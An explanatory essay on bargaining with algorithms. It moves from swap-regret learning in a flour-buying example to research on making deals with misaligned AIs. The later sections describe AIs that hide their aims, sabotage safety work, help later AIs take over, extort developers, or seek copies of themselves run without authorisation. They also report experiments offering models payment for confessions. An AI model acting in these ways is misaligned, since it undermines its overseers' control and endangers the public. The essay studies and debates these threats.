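| | Standard | Premium | Old mill |
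|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh wheat | 110, 200 | 100, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Old wheat | −200, 200 | −100, 400 | 0, 0 |

First suppose the mill commits to using old wheat in a fixed share of weeks, chosen at random, and Rosa plays her best response. If she buys standard flour, the mill earns €200 a week. She buys premium only if at most half of it comes from old wheat, so premium earns the mill at most 0.5 × €400 = €200 a week. The mill can therefore earn at most €200 a week. This is its Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first when the other side then plays its best response.

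The mill can do better by changing its behaviour over time. Each week, Rosa picks the option that would have earned her the most in total since the start.

1. For 50 weeks, the mill uses fresh wheat. Rosa buys standard flour, whose total reaches €5,500, compared with €5,000 for premium.
2. In week 51, the mill switches to old wheat for good. Standard's total falls by €200 a week and premium's by €100. After five weeks they are level at €4,500, and she moves to premium.
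3. Premium now loses her €100 a week, but the good first year keeps its total above zero until week 100. She goes on buying it, and the mill earns €400 a week.

Over the 100 weeks, the mill earns €29,000, or €290 a week. Rosa's gains and losses cancel out, leaving her with €0. She still has no regret, because no single option, chosen every week, would have earned her more.

She would notice the problem if she looked separately at the 45 weeks in which she bought premium. She would have been €4,500 better off if she had gone back to her old mill in those weeks. Swap regret measures this missed gain as the most a learner could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, with a separate replacement for each action. For a no-swap-regret learner, the missed gain per round, averaged over all rounds, shrinks towards zero.

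Deng and colleagues prove that against a no-swap-regret learner, an opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. To see why, sort the rounds by what the learner did:

- In all the weeks when Rosa bought premium, the mill used some mixture of fresh and old wheat.
- If she has almost no swap regret, premium was close to her best response to that mixture.
- So the mill earned about what it would have earned by committing to the mixture openly, which can't exceed its Stackelberg value.
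- The same is true of her standard weeks and her old-mill weeks, and therefore of the average.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains how such a learner escapes the trap. When the learner switches to a new action, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it uses that action, so old successes don't count. By this method, Rosa would have judged premium by its results for her after week 55 and left within a few weeks.

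Rosa can use this without any algorithm by keeping a separate account for each supplier and product, starting on the day she begins buying. She can also shorten her list of options, because Deng and colleagues show that with only two actions, every no-regret learner is also a no-swap-regret learner. If she had never considered premium flour, the mill couldn't have averaged more than €200.

### What the guarantee leaves open

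The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. According to Hartline, a known method keeps average swap regret below

2*h* × √(*k* × ln *k* / *n*),

where *k* is the number of actions, *n* the number of rounds and *h* the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. In the flour game, *k* is 3 and *h* is €310. After 100 weeks, the limit is €113 a week, which is more than Rosa could gain in a good week. To bring it below €10, she would need about 12,700 weeks, or more than 240 years. This is a worst case, and she might learn faster. But the property is more useful for software that makes a thousand decisions a day and would reach the same point in under two weeks.

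Even a small amount of regret can be worth a lot to the other side. Suppose a Tuesday delivery is €1 better for Rosa than a Monday one, while a Monday delivery is worth €1,000 to the mill. If the mill gets her to accept Monday in half of all weeks, she loses an average of 50 cents a week and the mill gains €500. She would hardly notice the loss, but she could have charged the mill for accepting Monday.

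Private information causes a more serious problem. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues about a buyer who privately knows the value of the goods and bids using one of the common no-regret rules. A seller that understands the rule can extract the buyer's entire surplus. In games with private information, even no-swap-regret isn't enough, and the learner has to meet stronger conditions. Rosa's flour purchases are games of this kind because her €500 limit is private.

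The guarantee also covers only one learner at a time. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that an opponent can exploit several learners jointly even if none of them has swap regret. In a version of the paper's example, two bakeries each try to guess which of two days a mill will have cheap flour, and the mill gains whenever they come on different days. If the mill picks the day at random, lucky streaks push both bakeries towards the same day. If it strictly alternates, both stay close to fifty-fifty and come on different days about half the time, so the mill gains by following a pattern. The proven gain is only about six millionths of the stake per round, but it does not shrink over time.

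Collina and colleagues also found learning rules that prevent this, but the rules require the learners to compute an equilibrium in every round. They show that no fast method can work for all games unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. A group of bakeries could avoid the problem by buying through one cooperative, which would deal with the mill as a single learner.

Finally, the Stackelberg value may be almost the whole surplus. If a supplier commits to €499 a tonne, a perfect learner will learn to accept that price, which is consistent with the theorem. Rosa won't get a larger share of the surplus by learning better, but she might by making a commitment of her own.

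### How a simple player can gain

In *Bounded versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet studied a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning power and one restricted to simple machines. Such a machine has a limited number of states, each of which prescribes an action, and the other side's last move determines the next state. They also required that the other side be able to bring the machine from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

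The clever player then has a strategy that is best against every such machine. It experiments until it knows how the machine works, then plays the best response from then on. The experiments don't reduce its long-run payoff, because it can undo their effects. Since the clever player will adapt to any machine, the simple player can pick the one for which the clever player's best response suits her. In some games she gets more this way than she could have by being clever herself.

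Rosa's machine could have two states. In the first state, she signs a contract at €420 a tonne or less. If the supplier asks for more, she moves to the second state and buys from her old mill for a year. She returns to the first state when the supplier offers €420 or less. An agent that tries €490, €450 and €430 loses the sale each time. At €420 it earns the supplier €2,000 a year, which is the most any behaviour can earn, and Rosa saves €8,000.

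This is the same acceptance rule as before, but repetition removes one of its weaknesses. In a single deal, the rule depended on the agent believing that Rosa would refuse a contract that saved her €3,000. Over several years, the agent can test whether she will. Each test costs Rosa a year's savings, however, so she should publish the rule along with a list of the offers she has refused under it. The agent can then see from the list that she follows the rule, without having to test her.

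Being simple doesn't always help. Gilboa and Samet show that if the class of machines is slightly larger, the clever player no longer has one strategy that is best against all of them. If Rosa might never come back after one bad offer, a supplier that has been charging €410 would have reason not to test €420, and one that asked for €430 by mistake could never repair the mistake. Her refusals should therefore end after a stated time.

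The advantage also disappears if the other side doesn't adapt. An agent that expects to deal with Rosa only once has no reason to learn her rule, and an agent whose supplier has already set it a minimum of €490 can't adapt to it. Rosa also has to keep to her limit. If she signs at €440 in one difficult year, the agent learns that she gives way in difficult years and may try to cause another one.

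Her flour tests are an exception. She should commit to how often she tests but keep choosing the deliveries at random, so that the mill can't predict which ones she will test.

### A policy for annual flour contracts

Many buyers decide whether to renew by comparing the new price with the supplier's last one, which lets the supplier raise their limit with each renewal. Suppose Rosa signs at €415 a tonne and renews whenever the increase is 3% or less. The supplier's agent raises the price by exactly 3% each year. After six renewals she pays €495.50, even if the market price never moved, and her annual saving has shrunk from €8,500 to about €450.

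A published policy could prevent this:

> Rosa's bakeries choose a flour supplier once a year from sealed bids submitted on the standard form by 31 March. They sign the cheapest bid if its full cost per tonne is at most the published flour price on that day plus €5. Otherwise they sign nothing new that year. They do not discuss prices between reviews. A mill that breaks its contract cannot bid at the next two reviews.

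When flour is at €415, the limit is €420, as in her mandate. The limit moves with a figure that no single mill controls, so what a supplier charges her this year can't affect what she accepts next year.

If flour is as likely to rise by €30 as to fall by €30, she loses nothing on average by refusing to discuss prices between reviews, and the agent doesn't learn which discounts tempt her. Refusing will sometimes look foolish, though. If flour falls by €30 in June, the agent may offer her a €10 discount in exchange for two more years, and she would decline and go on paying €30 above the market. In another year flour may rise by €30, and she would pay €30 below the market.

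But with the daily price movements of €4 assumed earlier, the price typically moves by about €63 over 250 working days, or €6,300 on her contract. If she can't absorb that, the contract can adjust her price every three months by the change in the published flour price. Her price would still follow the market, but by a formula that leaves the agent nothing to negotiate. The policy covers only prices, so she keeps her right to leave if the flour is bad.

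The two-year exclusion comes from a rough calculation. In the earlier example, a mill could save €600 by sending poor flour once, and a contract at €420 earns it €2,000 a year. If three equally good mills bid, missing one review costs a mill a one-in-three chance of that profit, or about €667, which is barely more than it gains by cheating, while missing two costs it about €1,333.

Publishing the limit also has drawbacks. If only one mill bids, it will bid €420 even if it could have gone as low as €405. If several mills bid and all keep bidding just below €420, they may have stopped competing, as the German petrol stations seem to have done. Inviting a mill from another region would help, since its software has no history of bidding against the others.

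The €5 may also turn out to be wrong. Rosa could reconsider it every third year, based on what other bakeries paid rather than what her suppliers tell her. If she changed it whenever a review failed, the mills could raise it by all staying away for a year.

Some bids will fail the review for honest reasons. After a poor harvest, the best bid might be €450 when the formula allows only €420, and refusing it would lose her €5,000. If that happens one year in ten, the policy costs her an average of €500 a year. Without a policy, a single supplier that knows she will sign anything below €500 could cost her nearly €8,000 in each of the other nine years.

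## Dealing with an AI that bargains for itself

So far the supplier's agent has worked for the supplier, which signs the contract, keeps the money and can be taken to court over both. Suppose that during the talks the agent offers Rosa €5 off every tonne if she runs a copy of it on the bakery's computer. The supplier gains nothing from that, so the agent seems to be bargaining for itself. Rosa would save €500 a year, but no court would treat the agent as a party to a contract, and she would be helping it act without the supplier's knowledge. She should refuse and tell the supplier.

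Companies that develop AI may not be able to walk away so easily. A model can acquire aims that its developers never intended (researchers call this misalignment) and hide them. Some researchers suggest offering such a model something in return for disclosing its aims or working honestly. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that the model only has to act as if it can make deals. It doesn't need feelings. In this sense, an AI "wants" something if being offered it changes the AI's behaviour.

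### What each side could offer

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris described such a deal in June 2025, in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. They have in mind an AI that sabotages its developer's safety work when it can, but has at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It could help people guard against stronger AIs that come later. The deal would go roughly like this:

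1. The developer offers to donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since the AI can't own anything itself.
2. If the AI accepts, the developer trains it on documents about the deal, so that copies of it working elsewhere know what they agreed to.
3. The AI demonstrates its misalignment, stops sabotaging research, reports security flaws or gives honest advice.
4. When the developer can confirm part of this help, the foundation spends part of the money as the AI wishes, within safe limits. The rest stays in escrow until people have better tools for finding out what the AI did.

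The AI might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. A newer model will soon replace it, and it probably can't make that model share its aims, since its own developers failed to make it share theirs. It could secretly help a later AI take over and hope for a reward, but the later AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't promise one.

People and an early AI could both gain from a deal. In an invented example, without a deal, people have a 60% chance of keeping control of the future, a later AI has a 39% chance of taking it, and the early AI has a 1% chance. With the early AI's help, people's chance rises to 81% and the later AI's falls to 19%. If people promise the early AI 5% of whatever they control, its expected share rises from 1% to about 4%, and people's rises from 60% to about 77%. Both gains come entirely from the later AI's reduced chance of taking control.

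With only two parties, it is harder to find a surplus. *Agenda*, a post about trading with partly misaligned AIs, gives the example of an 80/20 split between developers and an AI that would otherwise have a 20% chance of taking over. If the developers reveal defences that cut that chance to 5%, the AI's share shrinks too. But if both sides care only about their average share, the original 80/20 split gives each what it could expect from a fight. They gain from agreeing only if fighting causes losses. If a fight would destroy a tenth of everything, the expected shares are 72% and 18%, which leaves a surplus of 10% to divide.

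An AI that dislikes risk would settle for less. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training models to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If an AI valued resources by their square root, a 20% chance of everything would be worth the same to it as a guaranteed 4%, because 0.2 × √100 = √4. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested paying more to AIs that value resources in proportion to the amount. Every AI would then have a reason to claim to be one, so people would need a way to check.

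### What the AI has to show

Pan's *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* compares three things that people might buy.

| What people buy | When they can check it | Which copies of the AI must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | Usually at once | One is enough |
| Honest work | Sometimes only years later | Possibly many |
| No attempt to take over | Mostly in hindsight | Nearly all, for a long time |

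Evidence is the easiest thing to buy from an AI. If the AI points to a hidden weakness it put in the company's code, an engineer can confirm it the same day. But a misaligned AI may have nothing so convincing to show. One suggestion in the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers* is to pay something for an admission and more for proof. An AI could make up a confession to collect the money, so Stastny and colleagues would probably pay only an AI that is actually scheming and able to help.

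Honest work is harder to verify. A developer can test whether a program runs, and proofs of performance would help with some other tasks, but the developer can't easily tell whether an AI kept its best research idea to itself. Stastny and colleagues would have the developer keep the records and judge the work later, when better tools can show whether the AI cheated. This won't satisfy an AI that wants its payment now, but paying it in advance would weaken its reason to work well.

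Even an AI that intends to keep a deal may be unable to bind its other copies or its future self. Its aims might differ from one conversation to the next, or change as it reflects on them. A deal that can be completed within one conversation avoids this problem.

### Convincing an AI whose inputs people control

Developers choose a model's training data and routinely test models in invented situations. So when someone offers an AI money for a confession, it has good reason to suspect that the offer is a test. It also risks a lot by confessing, since the developer may retrain or withdraw it.

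Suppose staying silent is worth 1 to the AI, a confession with payment is worth 5, and a confession without payment is worth 0. The AI should confess only if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the offer is real. A larger payment that made confession worth 10 would lower that threshold to 10%, but Stastny and colleagues warn that a very generous offer may be harder to believe.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes three policies that developers could adopt:

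- They don't deceive AIs about deals, even in experiments.
- They choose an "honesty string", a piece of text that they include only when everything they tell the AI is true, and stop outsiders from using it.
- They compensate an AI that suffers harm by helping them, especially if they deceived it.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into sample rules for a company. Only designated staff could use the honesty marker, and an officer would review every use each quarter. The company would also save every deployed model so that it could compensate the model later. But researchers learn a lot from invented situations, and the rules would require them to give up some of these.

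A suspicious AI might still wonder whether the policy itself is real. Digital signatures don't easily solve this. Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without an outside tool, and the developer could tamper with the tool. Pan is more hopeful about an AI that does research for its developer. To be useful, it has to know a lot about AI, including how hard it is to implant false beliefs in a model. If faking the evidence for a deal would cost the developer more than paying what it promised, the AI can reasonably believe the offer. But Pan adds that today's models have no source of information that is secure against tampering.

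Even considering an offer can be risky for the AI, because the developer remembers what it revealed, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. Pan suggests telling every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that its willingness to talk doesn't reveal whether it is. *Agenda* proposes that delegates for the two sides negotiate in a sealed environment and then lose their memories, much like the agents that traded Rosa's baking method in protected hardware. The agreed terms would still partly reveal how strong each side's position was.

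### Promises that a court can enforce

A developer can lose interest in paying once it has the AI's help, and the AI can't sue. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, gets around this with human intermediaries. With an invented payment of $1 million, the scheme would work as follows:

1. The AI names several people it trusts, preferably in different countries.
2. The developer signs a contract with each of them. The person publicly recommends that AIs work for the developer. In return, the developer owes that person $1 million if the AI is safe and useful until the end of 2028 and would spend the money acceptably.
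3. Each person promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce this second promise.
4. If the developer doesn't pay, the person can sue and promises to spend any settlement as the AI asks.

The AI then has to trust people it chose and courts that already enforce contracts between humans, but it doesn't have to trust the developer.

One commenter on the proposal objected that the developer could fake the contracts. Nardo had no clever solution, but thought it would be harder to fool an AI that works freely on the internet than one whose every input the developer edits. A fake email from a trusted person is easier to produce than a fake video call. Another commenter replied that giving the AI this freedom also makes it harder to verify what it does.

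The trusted people might be tempted to keep the money. An escrow agent could hold it instead, and they would only judge whether the AI had met the conditions. Escrow would also help with one commenter's objection that courts are too slow, since a stronger AI might take over before a lawsuit ended. The commenter would leave disputes to a future, far more capable AI. Others worried about paying too early. Nardo agreed that AIs shouldn't control large resources until the danger has passed, but would make small, harmless payments now, such as a $100 donation to a charity the AI chooses.

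The contracts deal well with a developer that refuses to pay, but they do much less to address an AI's doubt that the contracts exist. Nardo now thinks that most of the promises' credibility would come from the particular people who make them.

### Real offers to models

Researchers have made AI models a few small offers and paid what they promised. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, with more for better evidence. They ran each model five times, and six of the 70 runs produced a report, five from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most reports described familiar flaws, such as made-up facts and biased text. One described the model's own interest in winning the bounty as a mild form of scheming.

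Finlinson and West split the money equally among the six reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share went to alignment research, as it had asked. Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked for tests of its biases, so they ran one and found a moderate tendency towards stereotypes. Some models from other companies described similar flaws in themselves but called them imperfections, so the results may partly reflect how each company's models interpret the word "misaligned".

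Models disclosed even less in later rounds. According to *Xodarap's Shortform*, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reported misalignment in July 2025, and in December all ten newer models declined in every run. They may have had nothing to report, but a model that distrusted the offer would also have declined.

Transformer describes an experiment with Claude 3 Opus by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They gave the model a chance to object openly to tasks it didn't want to do, so that it would have less reason to deceive them. It objected more than 75% of the time. The chance to object seems to have mattered, but there is little sign that payment did, since adding money changed the model's behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections on to Fish. The researchers still donated the promised $4,000.

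### If the AI commits first

Even with believable promises, the two sides have to agree on a price, and whoever can bind itself first has an advantage. DiGiovanni's model of bargaining between AIs has two phases. In the first, each agent can do three things:

- It can commit to part of a policy and decide the rest later.
- It can open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other side's commitments.
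- It can prepare, for instance by thinking longer or developing ways to make more complex commitments.

Each agent eventually commits to a program, a procedure that takes the other agent's program into account, so its demands can depend on how the other would respond. In the second phase, once each knows the other's program, the agents exchange demands and state what they will do if the talks fail, which may include starting a conflict. In this model, the agents can mispredict each other, so their demands may still clash.

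The following example applies DiGiovanni's model to slow human negotiators facing an AI, which goes beyond what he claims.

Suppose a deal between a developer and an AI has a surplus of 100. The developer's board needs three months to adopt a policy, but the AI can bind itself in a second, and it commits to accepting no less than 90. If the board learns this before it has committed to anything, it takes the remaining 10, just as Rosa accepted €490 from the agent that would never go lower. If the board had committed first to refusing anything below 50, the AI would have done best to ask for 50, so the board gets 40 less by moving second.

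The board could instead refuse to receive any commitments until it has made its own. A demand for 90 then can't influence the board, because nobody will read it in time. It can only clash with the board's 50 and leave both sides with nothing, so an AI that knows this does better to ask for 50. But the AI may suspect that someone on the board will look early. It may also refuse to receive the board's commitments for the same reason and lock in 90, a risk that DiGiovanni points out.

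If the chance of such a clash is *q*, people get (1 − *q*) × 50 on average by refusing to listen, compared with 10 if they listen and give in. Refusing is better as long as *q* is below 80%. If a clash would start a conflict that left people 100 worse off than no deal, refusing would be better only if *q* were below about 27%.

Closing the channel also achieves nothing unless the board can then commit itself and prove to the AI that it has. If the AI can't trust people's promises to pay, it can't trust their threats to refuse either. The board would do better to adopt a partial commitment before any talks begin, such as never accepting less than half the surplus. But that rule is harder to apply than Rosa's €8,000 threshold, because the AI can exaggerate its outside option to make the surplus look smaller.

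### Which protections survive

Splitting a deal into small stages still works. A developer could pay $1,000 for one security flaw and confirm it before deciding whether to buy another. If the developer can get the same help from another model, it has an alternative, much like Rosa's second mill, and can refuse a high price. Escrow also works as long as banks and courts still function.

A cooling-off period is much less useful when an AI bargains for itself. Developers can return money, but the AI can't take back a confession, and people may be unable to recover power they have given it. A deposit doesn't help if the AI owns nothing to forfeit. A published limit like Rosa's would also have less effect, because an AI that expects to be replaced in six months has little reason to adapt to it.

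The AI may also become powerful enough that it no longer benefits from keeping the agreement. In the earlier example, it gave up a 1% chance of control for an expected share of about 4%. If it later has a 20% chance, it gains by breaking the deal, unless it strongly dislikes risk. Stastny and colleagues hope that an AI will keep its word because it receives its share only if people stay in control, but in this case the share is too small to give it enough reason to do so. Shorter deals would let people renegotiate before the AI's position changed much, although the AI would demand more each time. Better security would limit those demands by making the AI's alternatives worse.

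### The case against making deals

Some critics would not bargain with misaligned AIs at all. A commenter on Nardo's proposal argued that it gives AIs more ways to manipulate people and makes blackmail more credible. AIs that argue their case well might get the most, regardless of what they deserve. If such bargaining became normal, researchers might also start making deals on their own.

*Agenda* acknowledges that trades and threats can be hard to tell apart. An AI that offers to fix a flaw for money is selling help, but demanding money not to exploit the flaw is extortion. If people pay the extortionist, other AIs have a reason to make threats too.

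It is also unclear who could sign such a deal. In the earlier example, people promised 5% of the future, but no company can promise that, and future generations might not honour it. A commenter on Pan's taxonomy expected governments to strongly disapprove of companies that negotiate with systems they know to be misaligned. Deals may also be useful only briefly. If AI improves quickly, a model could go from too weak to be worth bargaining with to too strong to be satisfied with anything people can offer.

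A deal might also strengthen an AI whose aims are worse than those of the later AI it helps to stop. Pan thinks people will seldom know enough about either AI's aims to decide on this basis, but recommends studying an AI's motives before rewarding it, unless the reward is very small. If an AI wants only something harmless and easy to provide, withholding it until the AI cooperates may be wrong.

These objections apply most strongly to large payments and long promises. Someone who pays $1,000 for evidence that an engineer can confirm the same day gives the AI little power and doesn't have to trust it for long. Even so, Transformer points out that an AI could scheme just so it could sell the evidence of its scheming. The developer could pay only for evidence of misconduct that began before it announced the offer, but that would stop working once AIs expected another offer.
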